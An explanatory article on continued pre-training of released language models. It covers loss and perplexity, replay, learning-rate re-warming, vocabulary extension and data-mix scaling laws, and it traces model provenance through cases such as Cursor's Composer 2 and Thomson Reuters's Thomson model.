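# Continued pre-training of released AI models: effects on capability, safety and the tracing of a model's origin

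## What continued pre-training is and what model provenance means

Continued pre-training means training an existing language model further on a large new body of text, using the same method that first built it. The new text may be computer code, court opinions, medical papers or Arabic writing. Anyone with enough computing power can do this to an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published its trained parameters for download. The result is a new model, often with a new name, whose abilities come partly from the original developer's training and partly from the later training by someone else. Model provenance is the record or evidence of where such a model came from, including the earlier models it was built from and the data used in training.

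### Weights, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next.

Pre-training begins with random weights, as Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains. A training program runs real text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each token that actually followed, and shifts the weights slightly so that the same text would have been more probable. The measure is the cross-entropy loss:

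$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $T$ the number of tokens in the text, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ the probability the model assigns to the true token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{\ell(\theta)}$.

Suppose a model is given "The court" and the next three tokens are "denied", "the" and "motion", to which it assigned probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If further training on court opinions raises the probabilities to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, the loss falls to 0.92 and the perplexity to about 2.5.

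Loss and perplexity can each be calculated from the other, so writers use them interchangeably. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses "log-perplexity" for the loss. The choice of text to measure the loss on matters more. Researchers use held-out text, which the model never saw in training. In a continued pre-training run, they can measure the loss on both text from the new field and text of the original kind. The loss should fall on the new text, while a rise on the original kind is a sign of forgetting.

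Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so losses per token are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a Korean-focused model, puts the model's pre-training at 12.5 trillion tokens by the model's own tokenizer and at more than 15 trillion by any of the others in its comparison. A descendant that keeps its parent's tokenizer avoids this problem when the two are compared.

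Loss also misses changes that matter for safety. As Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pre-training loss does not depend on the later stage in which a model learns, among other things, to be helpful, honest and harmless. A developer who watches only the loss on medical text will see the model get better at medicine, but not whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

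### The order of the stages

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous stage produced. The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate weights of its Olmo 3 models for every stage, which makes them a convenient example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give this order:

1. Pre-training, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad text.
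2. Mid-training, on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge.
3. Long-context extension, on 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on model size, so that the model can handle long documents.
4. Supervised fine-tuning, on examples of good responses.
5. Preference tuning, on pairs of a better and a worse response.
6. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

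The third stage produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The remaining stages, called post-training, turn it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and usually declines harmful ones. The distinction is somewhat blurred because the Olmo team deliberately included instruction data in the mid-training mix.

The stages of training differ in how they calculate the loss, and even more in how much data they use. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a training set-up for the earlier OLMo 2 in which mid-training still uses cross-entropy on running text, while supervised fine-tuning counts the loss only on the assistant's tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens. For SmolLM3, another open model, it gives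 8 trillion tokens of pre-training, 3.2 trillion of mid-training and 37.5 billion of post-training. In both models, post-training, which shapes the assistant's behaviour, accounts for less than one percent of the tokens.

Continued pre-training takes less time than training a model from scratch. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including roughly 47 days before post-training began, and Ettinger and colleagues put the total cost at $2.75 million. Developers who start from published weights avoid most of that cost.

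### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Continued pre-training resumes next-token prediction on plain text, starting from already trained weights. The amount of text varies widely. Faroz (2025), in *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, cites one team that trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 23.9 billion tokens of financial text, equal to about 8 percent of its original training, and another that trained a 15-billion-parameter model on up to a trillion tokens beyond its first 8 trillion.

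Fine-tuning uses labelled examples or model conversations instead of running text, and usually much less data. It may change all the weights or only a small added set. Because the two kinds of training differ in scale and material, findings about one may not apply to the other. For example, fine-tuning a model on a few thousand conversations may show that its refusals are fragile, but not how continued pre-training on a hundred billion tokens of case law would affect them.

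Mid-training is harder to separate from continued pre-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) defines it as a stage between pre-training and post-training in both computing power and data, and lists expansion into new domains and languages among its aims, which is also the purpose of continued pre-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that "mid-training" has no standard definition and propose distinguishing the two by their data. In their usage, mid-training mixes specialised text with general text, and continued pre-training is the extreme case with no general text. But many developers also add general text during what they call continued pre-training, a practice known as replay. Release is the more useful boundary for tracing a model's origin, because mid-training happens before the original developer releases the model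 and continued pre-training happens afterwards.

Merging combines the corresponding weights of related models without any training, in the simplest case by averaging them. Ettinger and colleagues included merging in their own training sequence, running mid-training twice in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and merging the results.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student acquires some of the teacher's behaviour but none of its weights. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) avoided large-scale distillation because it requires a stronger teacher, which the student typically cannot surpass.

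| Method | What it takes in | What it changes | How much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | A released model and plain text from a new field or language | Usually all the weights | Typically billions of tokens, sometimes a trillion |
| Mid-training | The developer's own unfinished model and a mix of specialised and general text | Usually all the weights | 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3, 3.2 trillion in SmolLM3 |
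| Fine-tuning | A trained model and labelled examples or conversations | All the weights, or a small added set | From hundreds of examples to billions of tokens |
| Merging | Two or more related models | Produces a new set of weights by arithmetic | None |
| Distillation | A student model and a teacher's outputs | The student's weights only | Varies with the student and the aim |

Further training may start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and any result about safety depends on which. A base model has little refusal behaviour to lose, so whoever trains it further has to add that behaviour afterwards. An instruction-tuned model already has it, but further training may weaken it. Sometimes only the instruction-tuned version is available. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no released base version. Many technical reports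 also use "base model" for whatever model the training started from. Chen and colleagues use it for Qwen3.5-397B, which they also describe as an instruction-tuned reasoning model. "Parent" and "descendant" avoid this confusion because they don't specify what kind of model the parent was.

### The 2020 study behind the practice

Continued pre-training is older than today's chat assistants. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model already pre-trained on a wide range of text would still benefit from a second round of pre-training on text from the field where it would be used. Earlier studies had reported such benefits, but each covered a single field and used models pre-trained on a smaller and less varied body of text.

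The team took RoBERTa, a model pre-trained on more than 160 gigabytes of English text, and trained a separate copy for one pass over each of four domains: biomedical papers (7.55 billion tokens), computer science papers (8.10 billion), news (6.66 billion) and Amazon reviews (2.11 billion). They then fine-tuned these copies and the original RoBERTa on eight text-classification tasks, two from each domain, and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

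Seven of the eight scores rose. The largest gain was in identifying why one scientific paper cites another, where the score went from 63.0 to 75.4 out of 100. The score for sorting news stories by topic stayed at 93.9. Gains were more consistent in fields further from RoBERTa's original training data, which had included a lot of news. On held-out news text, the loss rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16.

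To test whether more text of any kind would have produced the same improvement, the team gave each task a copy of RoBERTa adapted to the wrong domain, for example a biomedical model for the review tasks. These copies scored below the correctly adapted ones on all eight tasks, and below the unadapted RoBERTa on five, so the improvement came mostly from the text's relevance. A further experiment also supported this. Training only on the unlabelled text of the task itself, a far smaller corpus, beat training on the whole domain in five of the eight tasks.

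*Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) still uses this design, applying it to a newer model of the same family with 13 billion words of US court opinions and comparing the result with training from scratch. The 2020 study's numbers apply less well to current assistants. RoBERTa learned to fill in masked tokens using the words on both sides, whereas a modern language model predicts each token from the ones before it. RoBERTa also had no post-training and no refusals, so the 2020 study is evidence about gains in a field but not about safety.

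### Three questions about origin

Asking where a model came from means asking three things, and the answers can point to three different organisations.

Model provenance can mean whose weights the training started from. This is descent in the strict sense, and it does not depend on what the model's maker declares.

Provenance also covers whose data the model learned from. A descendant has learned from both the new corpus and everything its parent was trained on. The parent's data is often beyond the control of the descendant's developers. Chen and colleagues, for example, chose their own training text carefully but concede that they had no control over the data behind their open-weight parent. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose from one release to the next, uses a checklist that includes the size of the training data, the mix of languages, whether a third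 party has direct access, and whether the description would let an outsider rebuild the data.

The last part of a model's provenance is which other models' outputs it learned from. Developers now use models to write exercises, sample answers and whole documents for training other models, so behaviour can pass between models that share no weights.

The provenance of Composer 2.5, a programming model from the American company Cursor, is only partly public. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, its weights come from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor has not disclosed the additional pre-training data or which model generated the synthetic tasks it used in fine-tuning.

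For example, one company trains a released model, P, further on code and gets A. Another trains P further on Arabic and gets B. A third developer averages the weights of A and B to get a merged model, M. A fourth starts from random weights and trains a new model, D, on answers that B generated.

```
          P
        /   \
       A     B . . . . > D
        \   /
          M

   solid line:  descent by weights
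   dotted line: learning from outputs
```

The links from P to A, from P to B, from A to M and from B to M are all descent by weights. The link from B to D is not. Writing A as P plus a change $\Delta_A$, and B as P plus a change $\Delta_B$, gives

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) = P + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$$

so the parent is present in the merge at full strength, while each later contribution is halved. A and B are siblings: their weights resemble each other although neither came from the other, which means that resemblance alone does not establish who copied whom. D would look unrelated to all of them in its weights, and might still answer questions much as B does. Had its developer started from some other released model, D would have one line of descent by weights and a separate debt for outputs.

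In 2026 these questions apply to commercial products and to systems that governments commission. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. Thomson Reuters built Thomson, a model for legal, tax and news work, on Alibaba's Qwen. GDN Online reported that MiniMax delivered humain-m3, an Arabic model, to the Saudi company Humain after further pre-training on more than a trillion tokens. All three models have Chinese parents and serve customers outside China, who have practical reasons to ask what the models inherited from those parents.

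## How a continued pre-training run is built

Much of the work in a continued pre-training run comes before the training. The developer picks a parent model, cleans a corpus, decides how much general text to mix in, and tests learning rates on short runs. Thomson Reuters's Thomson model is a well-documented example from August 2026. Chen and colleagues put the processor cost of its final three-week training run at under $450,000. They estimate that the whole development effort cost about $40 million, most of it for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse.

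### Choosing the parent

The parent model determines the new model's size, architecture and initial strengths, but those strengths don't reliably predict the result. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two base models of the same size to Estonian. About 40 percent of Apertus 8B's original training data was in languages other than English, while Llama 3.1 8B's was mostly English. Before continued pre-training, Apertus averaged 63.6 on Estonian tests and Llama averaged 54.0. Afterward, Llama averaged 69.5 and Apertus 68.0.

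Developers may also choose a parent model for its openness. In *H2LooP Spark Preview*, Singh, Nipane and colleagues (2026) chose Olmo 3 7B as the parent of a model for embedded-systems code, partly because Olmo's training data and code are public. A developer with access to the parent's data can mix some of it back in during the new run.

Chen and colleagues started from two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, which let them build on abilities that Alibaba had added in post-training. Training on plain text tends to damage those abilities, so they rewrote part of their corpus to resemble the questions and answers used in post-training. For this reason, they also call the stage "mid-training". Before this stage, they had already modified Alibaba's weights to change the answers to politically contested questions.

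### From 19 trillion tokens to 200 billion

Thomson Reuters holds decades of news, contracts, regulatory filings, statutes and case law. Together with DatologyAI, a data-curation company, the team reduced more than 19 trillion tokens of proprietary and public text to a training set of 200 billion. The pipeline had these steps:

1. Convert every source to a common document format.
2. Remove exact duplicates from sources that had many of them.
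3. Drop documents of unsuitable length, and cap the rest at 256,000 tokens.
4. Remove overlaps with test questions.
5. Filter out repetitive, badly formatted or uninformative documents.
6. Give more weight to documents that resemble the tasks the model will serve.
7. Rewrite selected documents.
8. Mix the sources in fixed proportions and shuffle them.

Step 4, decontamination, protects the later evaluation, because a high score may reflect memory instead of skill if a test question and its answer appear in the training text. Chen and colleagues looked for 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens) that occurred in both the corpus and a test. They did this before selecting any documents, so that no later step could favour text containing test material. The method catches copies but can miss paraphrased or translated questions, which may share no 13-gram with the original.

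Filtering rules depend on the field. Singh and colleagues removed drawings made of text characters and long separator lines from their code files, and rejected any sample in which these made up more than 70 percent of the content. They then kept only samples with recognisable code or at least 20 words of ordinary language, whereas a rule requiring fluent prose would have discarded much of their corpus.

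Testing every choice on a 397-billion-parameter model would have cost too much, so the Thomson team developed its filters and proportions on two 8-billion-parameter models, using public text in place of the company's own. Many test tasks give noisy results on small models, so the team scored twelve checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OLMo 2 7B, from early to late in its training, and kept the tasks on which scores rose reliably. The rank correlation between score and training tokens exceeded 0.7 on fewer than a third of the tasks.

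### Rewriting documents

A specialised archive may state each fact only once or twice, which is too seldom for a model to learn it well from next-token prediction. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) proposes having another model write many new texts from the archive and training on those. In its method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 lists the people, places and ideas in a document and then writes about how different combinations of them are related. In the paper's experiment, this turned 1.3 million tokens of books and articles into 455 million, about 350 times as many.

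After training on the new text, Llama 3 8B answered questions about the documents without access to them. Its accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling added roughly the same gain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the method again, reports a final gain 80 percent as large as the gain from giving the model the source documents while it answered. Repeatedly rephrasing the documents worked much less well and its benefit soon faded, so the variety of the rewriting matters as well as the volume.

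Thomson's corpus applies the idea on a far larger scale. About a third of it is curated proprietary documents, a third is synthetic rewrites of those documents, and a third is general text. In one published example, the source is a court opinion about prisoners challenging their transfer under a Wisconsin statute. The opinion is full of citations and leftover page formatting. The rewrite is a short case study with a summary of the facts, numbered legal questions, an analysis, and review questions with answers. It keeps the holdings and shortens the citations to the main case names.

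The model that rewrites the text can introduce errors, which the new model then learns as facts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data can contain such hallucinations and plan to target them in their next round of curation. The rewriting model, such as GPT-4, also becomes part of the new model's provenance.

### Adding tokens for a new language or script

A tokenizer built mainly on English tends to split words in other languages into many pieces. Suppose it splits a common Arabic word into six tokens, while a tokenizer made for Arabic would need two. Text made up of such words then takes three times as many prediction steps, and only a third as much of it fits into a training sequence of fixed length. To reduce this problem, developers can add tokens to the vocabulary before training begins.

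Each token has a row of numbers, called an embedding, in an input table that turns tokens into vectors. It also has a row in an output table that the model uses to score possible next tokens. Some models use one table for both. A new token needs new rows, and if these start out random, the model receives meaningless input wherever the token occurs. A common remedy on the input side is to average the rows of the pieces that the old tokenizer would have used:

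$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{s_j}$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the $k$ old pieces. The new token then starts near the meaning that the model already associates with those pieces, though the average loses their order.

On the output side, the danger is that untrained tokens take probability away from the old ones. The model computes a score $z_i = u_i \cdot h$ for each token, where $u_i$ is the token's output row and $h$ summarises the preceding text, and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i}$. If a new row is the average of all $V$ existing rows, its score is the average of the existing scores. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so

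$$e^{z_{\text{new}}} \le \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} e^{z_i}$$

Adding $n$ such tokens therefore leaves every old token with at least $V/(V+n)$ of its former probability. With 128,000 old tokens and 8,000 new ones, that is 94 percent, and the loss on text split into the old tokens rises by at most 0.06. This bound does not hold for random rows. The drawback of a plain average is that all the new tokens start with identical scores, and only training can separate them.

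Some developers first train only the new embedding rows, with the rest of the model frozen, and then train the whole model. Others train different parts of the model at different learning rates. Singh and colleagues did not need new tokens but still trained the embedding tables at half the learning rate of the other parts, because smaller changes to the tables had worked better in preliminary runs.

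Extending the vocabulary is optional, even for a new language. Dorkin and colleagues mention it as one of several techniques and improved Llama's Estonian without it. Changing the vocabulary makes losses per token harder to compare and leaves the parent and the descendant with embedding tables of different sizes.

### Why a finished model first gets worse

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. In its simplest form, an update is

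$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $g_t$ is the slope of the loss, estimated from one batch of text. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pre-training. A released model has therefore finished training at a small learning rate, and continuing at that rate teaches it new material slowly. Raising the rate again, known as re-warming, speeds up learning but at first makes the model worse.

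A model with a single weight $w$ shows why. Suppose its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ sets how steep the curve is, and each batch gives the slope $\lambda w$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The noise keeps the weight jumping around the minimum, and for a small constant learning rate $\eta$ the average loss is about $\eta\sigma^2/4$. A tenfold increase in the rate therefore raises this loss about tenfold, even though the data have not changed. The same mechanism applies to language models, though their loss curves are far more complicated.

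Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested the effect of re-warming, which means raising the learning rate again after it has decayed. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection from 2020, and let the learning rate fall to a tenth of its peak. They then raised it back to the peak and continued training on the same collection. Although the data had not changed, the loss on held-out Pile text rose by as much as 0.1. An early version of their work, *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), had studied re-warming on a 410-million-parameter model.

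Switching to SlimPajama, a newer English collection, brought the rise on Pile text to 0.35. With twice the peak learning rate, the rise was 0.2 from re-warming alone and 0.45 with the switch to SlimPajama. In both cases, the change of data added about 0.25.

*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two causes in a formula. One part describes the loss the model would have had if it had stayed on the old data with the same learning rates. To this the formula adds a term for the change of data:

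$$\Delta L = B\left(1-(1+E\,S)^{-\beta}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all continued pre-training steps so far, and $B$, $E$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to experiments. For the loss on old text, the term starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off towards $B$. Lowering the learning rate at the end of the run can undo part of the damage from re-warming, but it does not remove this term.

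Keeping the learning rate low throughout avoids most of the damage, but the model learns less. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, a model that stayed at the minimum rate forgot the least but also learned the least German. Raising the rate and then lowering it again gave the best results on new text. How gradually they raised it made little difference after 50 billion tokens of training.

### How replay limits the damage

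With replay, the updates also reflect general text that the model should keep predicting well. Ibrahim and colleagues held the total number of training tokens constant, so every replayed token displaced a new one. They continued training the Pile model on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Before this continued training, the model's loss on Pile text was 2.17. The table gives the final losses.

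| Share of replay | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Even 1 percent replay removed about half of the forgetting caused by training on German. The team settled on 5 percent replay for the newer English text and 25 percent for German. With those shares, the average of the losses on old and new data came within 0.02 of the average for a model trained from scratch on all the data, and training took much less compute. A 10-billion-parameter model gave a similar result with 5 percent replay on English. The German figures are weaker evidence because the team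 did not remove duplicates between the German training and test text, and ran each experiment only once.

Later work supports replay but does not settle on a single share. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found benefits from 25 and 50 percent replay in models from 99 million to 6 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average loss across all tasks was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25 percent and 0.97 with 50 percent. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, calls 5 to 15 percent a strong baseline. Developers often use more. Thomson's share is about a third, and in the Estonian corpus about three quarters of the 35.7 billion tokens were English text, code, mathematics and instruction data.

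That extra material may also help in the new field. When Dorkin and colleagues trained Llama on the Estonian text alone, it averaged 64.1 on Estonian tests, compared with 69.5 for the full mix. The comparison doesn't show which part of the mix raised the score, because the mix also contained new mathematics and instruction data.

Singh and colleagues report the opposite for embedded-systems code, where training on specialised text alone beat every mixture they tried. However, they froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, known as low-rank adapters, with about 839 million parameters in total. The result may not carry over to runs that change all the weights.

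Outsiders often can't replay the parent's original training data because its developer hasn't released it. Dorkin and colleagues approximated Llama's mix from Meta's published description. The Thomson team used DatologyAI's general collection of web text, code, mathematics and multilingual text. In trials, replacing a public replay set with this curated one raised average scores on code tests by 5.4 percentage points, so the quality of the replay data matters as well as its share of the mix.

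A newer approach lets the share change during training. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, four of whose six authors also worked on Thomson, score twice as many texts as the next batch can hold and train on the higher-scoring half. The score of a text $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $\ell_{\text{now}}$ is the loss of the model in training and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ the loss of a reference model. For general text, the reference is the untouched parent, so the score measures forgetting. For specialised text, it is a copy already trained on that field, so the score measures what remains to be learned. At the start nothing has been forgotten and specialised text fills the batches. As forgetting appears, the affected kinds of general text displace some of it.

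On legal text, the method matched the specialised loss of a 12-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed 10 percent of replay, while the increase in general loss fell from 0.125 to 0.071. It also reduced forgetting in Qwen3.5-9B, for which Thede and colleagues had to use another developer's data as replay. The advantage on test tasks was smaller for Qwen, probably because the substitute text was a less accurate guide to what the model was losing. The method requires training the specialised reference copy first and scoring the candidate texts at every step. This extra work offsets some of the work saved by not having to try several fixed shares of replay.

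### Calculating the share of specialised text

Scaling laws offer another way to choose the mix. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small experiments, that predicts the loss of larger ones. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, propose this one for continued pre-training:

$$L(N,D,r) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

$L$ is the predicted loss on one kind of text, either specialised or general. $N$ is the number of model parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $r$ is the share of those tokens that are of that kind. The other symbols are fitted constants, and $\eta$ here is an exponent, not the learning rate. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and corpus became. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the corpus grows. The last term is the penalty for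 having little text of the relevant kind, and $\epsilon$ keeps it finite when there is none.

A developer fits the formula twice, once for specialised text and once for general text. Raising the specialised share lowers the specialised loss but raises the general loss, so the developer sets a limit on the general loss and looks for the largest specialised share that stays within it. In one example, Que and colleagues wanted to teach chemistry to a 1.8-billion-parameter model using 10 billion tokens. The model's general loss before training was 2.8602, and they allowed it to rise by 3 percent, to 2.946. The formula gave a chemistry share of 92.4 percent. After training, the general loss was 2.9445, just under the limit.

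The best share of specialised text changes when that text is scarce. With only 5 billion tokens about music available, a lower share of music means more general text and a longer run. The formula predicted that music loss would be lowest at 73.2 percent music. Experimental results were consistent with this, with a loss of 0.7309 at that share, compared with 0.7398 at 80 percent and 0.7486 at 20 percent. These differences are small, but they suggest that adding some general text can help even a developer who cares only about music.

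Que and colleagues fitted the law on models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and up to 26 billion tokens, so applying it to a run of Thomson's size would be a long extrapolation. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) addresses the same problem with a different formula. It looks for mixes that lower the specialised loss without raising the general loss, and predicts how the best mix changes with the amount of training. Both laws predict only loss, so neither shows whether a chosen mix preserves refusals.

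### Setting the learning rate and running the training

Thomson's training sequences were 8,192 tokens long, and each step used a batch of 512 of them. That gives

$$8{,}192 \times 512 = 4{,}194{,}304$$

tokens per step, or about 4.2 million. One pass through 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 47,700 steps. The report's chart of the training loss also marks a second epoch, meaning a repeated pass over data, so the actual number of steps may have been different.

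Documents rarely fit a sequence length exactly. Dorkin and colleagues packed whole documents together into sequences of 4,096 tokens to avoid cutting them unnecessarily. Many of Thomson's documents were longer than a sequence. Chen and colleagues tried an extra stage on long texts but left it out of the final recipe because merging and later post-training largely restored the model's ability to handle long texts.

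To find the peak learning rate, the team ran short pilots at each model size, changing only the learning rate. The highest rates made training unstable, and the lowest reduced the loss too slowly. They chose the rate in between that reached the lowest stable loss. The best rate in a short pilot may not be the best over a full run, but the same rate also gave the best model after merging.

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, try to replace most of these pilots with a calculation. They measure the parent's loss on the new corpus and estimate how much training from scratch on that corpus would have produced the same loss. They add the planned training to that estimate, then use curves fitted on small models to predict the best learning rate and batch size for the total. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the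 predicted learning rate of 0.00005 gave an average test score of 51.3. A rate ten times higher gave 47.6, and a slightly lower one, 0.00003, gave 51.0. The method cut the work of searching for these settings by 70 to 90 percent. However, 82 percent of the corpus was general text, so this was a mild test of the method for moving a model into a very different field.

After a short warm-up to the peak, Thomson's learning rate followed inverse-square-root decay:

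$$\eta_t \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}$$

The rate at step 40,000 is half the rate at step 10,000, whether the run is going to last 50,000 steps or 500,000. The widely used cosine schedule, by contrast, follows a curve that reaches its minimum at a planned final step:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

This formula includes the length of the run, $T$, so a developer who obtains more data after step $T$ has to re-warm the learning rate. With inverse-square-root decay, the developer can keep training and decide later when to stop.

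Before it stops, a run still needs a final annealing phase, in which the learning rate drops quickly and the weights settle. Chen and colleagues lowered the rate linearly to its minimum over the last 20 percent of the token budget. In a single pass, that phase would begin around step 38,100 and cover about 40 billion tokens.

Ibrahim and colleagues had proposed a related design, with a long constant phase before the annealing. A developer can save the weights just before annealing and start the next round of training from there, without re-warming. They tested this only on a 405-million-parameter model and without changing the data. The design also requires the unannealed weights, which outsiders can get only if the original developer publishes them.

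*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows that the timing of this last phase also affects how best to use replay. Adding general text to the final stage lowered the loss on the specialised text itself. Without replay, training would have needed 1.87 times as much specialised data to do equally well on instruction-following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

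*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that this benefit of replay can disappear. Its experiments, more than 250 runs on models of up to 3 billion parameters, held both the total training and the amount of mathematical text constant, so mixing general text into the final stage meant introducing the mathematics earlier. The mix gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving all of the mathematics for the end when the learning rate fell throughout the run, but a higher loss when the rate stayed constant. Text introduced at the end of a long decay in the learning rate probably has little effect on the weights, so part of the apparent benefit of replay likely came from introducing the new text while the rate was still high.

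Losses were lowest when the learning rate stayed high after mathematics data was added and fell only during the last 10 to 40 percent of the remaining training time. Thomson's drop in the final fifth is within that range, although its learning rate had already been declining slowly. The experiments imitate a developer's own mid-training, when the learning rate has not yet fallen, so the best timing may differ for a finished model whose learning rate has been raised again.

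The annealed checkpoint was not yet Thomson. Chen and colleagues merged it with the weights from before continued pre-training and then began post-training.

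## What the further-trained model gains

Developers usually publish scores for a finished model, after merging and post-training, so continued pre-training may account for only part of any gain over its parent. For Composer 2, a programming model released in March 2026, Cursor also ran a smaller experiment on what continued pre-training contributes.

### Composer 2

Cursor compared candidate parents on perplexity on its own codebase, programming knowledge and state tracking, which means following how values change over a series of steps. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. *Composer 2 Technical Report* divides the continued pre-training into three phases:

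1. Most of the computing power went into training on a code-dominated mix, in sequences of about 32,000 tokens.
2. A shorter phase extended the sequences to about 256,000 tokens.
3. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning covered selected coding tasks.

The main text of the report gives no token count. The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

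The finished model scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a private benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' work, while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. On the public Terminal-Bench, the scores were 61.7 and 47.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the finished model scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 is 73.0, which would leave almost no gain.

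These scores don't separate the effect of continued pre-training from that of reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of continued pre-training, Cursor applied its recipe to a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, using three different amounts of compute. All three versions then received supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset and an identical reinforcement-learning run. Versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher reward after a fixed number of steps. Only the amount of continued pre-training differed, so the later stages cannot explain the difference in reward.

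In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's own summary, Rush concludes that better base knowledge "reliably" produces a better agent. The experiment tested only three versions of one small model, which is weak evidence for "reliably". It also varied the amount of text but not the kind, so it doesn't show that code helped more than other text would have. It doesn't show how much of Composer 2's 25-point lead over its parent on CursorBench came from continued pre-training, either.

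### Lower perplexity does not guarantee more knowledge

Singh and colleagues tested their embedded-systems model on code from nine public repositories that they had kept out of training. Perplexity fell from 3.92 for the parent, Olmo 3 7B, to 1.33. Most of that drop came in the first 2 billion training tokens, which brought perplexity down to 1.50. The paper's abstract gives 5.2 billion training tokens, but its detailed results report the perplexity of 1.33 at about 7.5 billion.

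Predicting the next token is much easier than writing a program. On held-out Linux kernel code, the model predicted 89.5 percent of tokens correctly when given the correct preceding code. In a separate test, when it had to continue code on its own, only 8.3 percent of its tokens in the Linux category matched the reference. An early deviation can change all the code that follows, and code that differs from the reference may still be correct. Compiling and running the output would show whether it works, but Singh and colleagues had not yet done this for embedded code.

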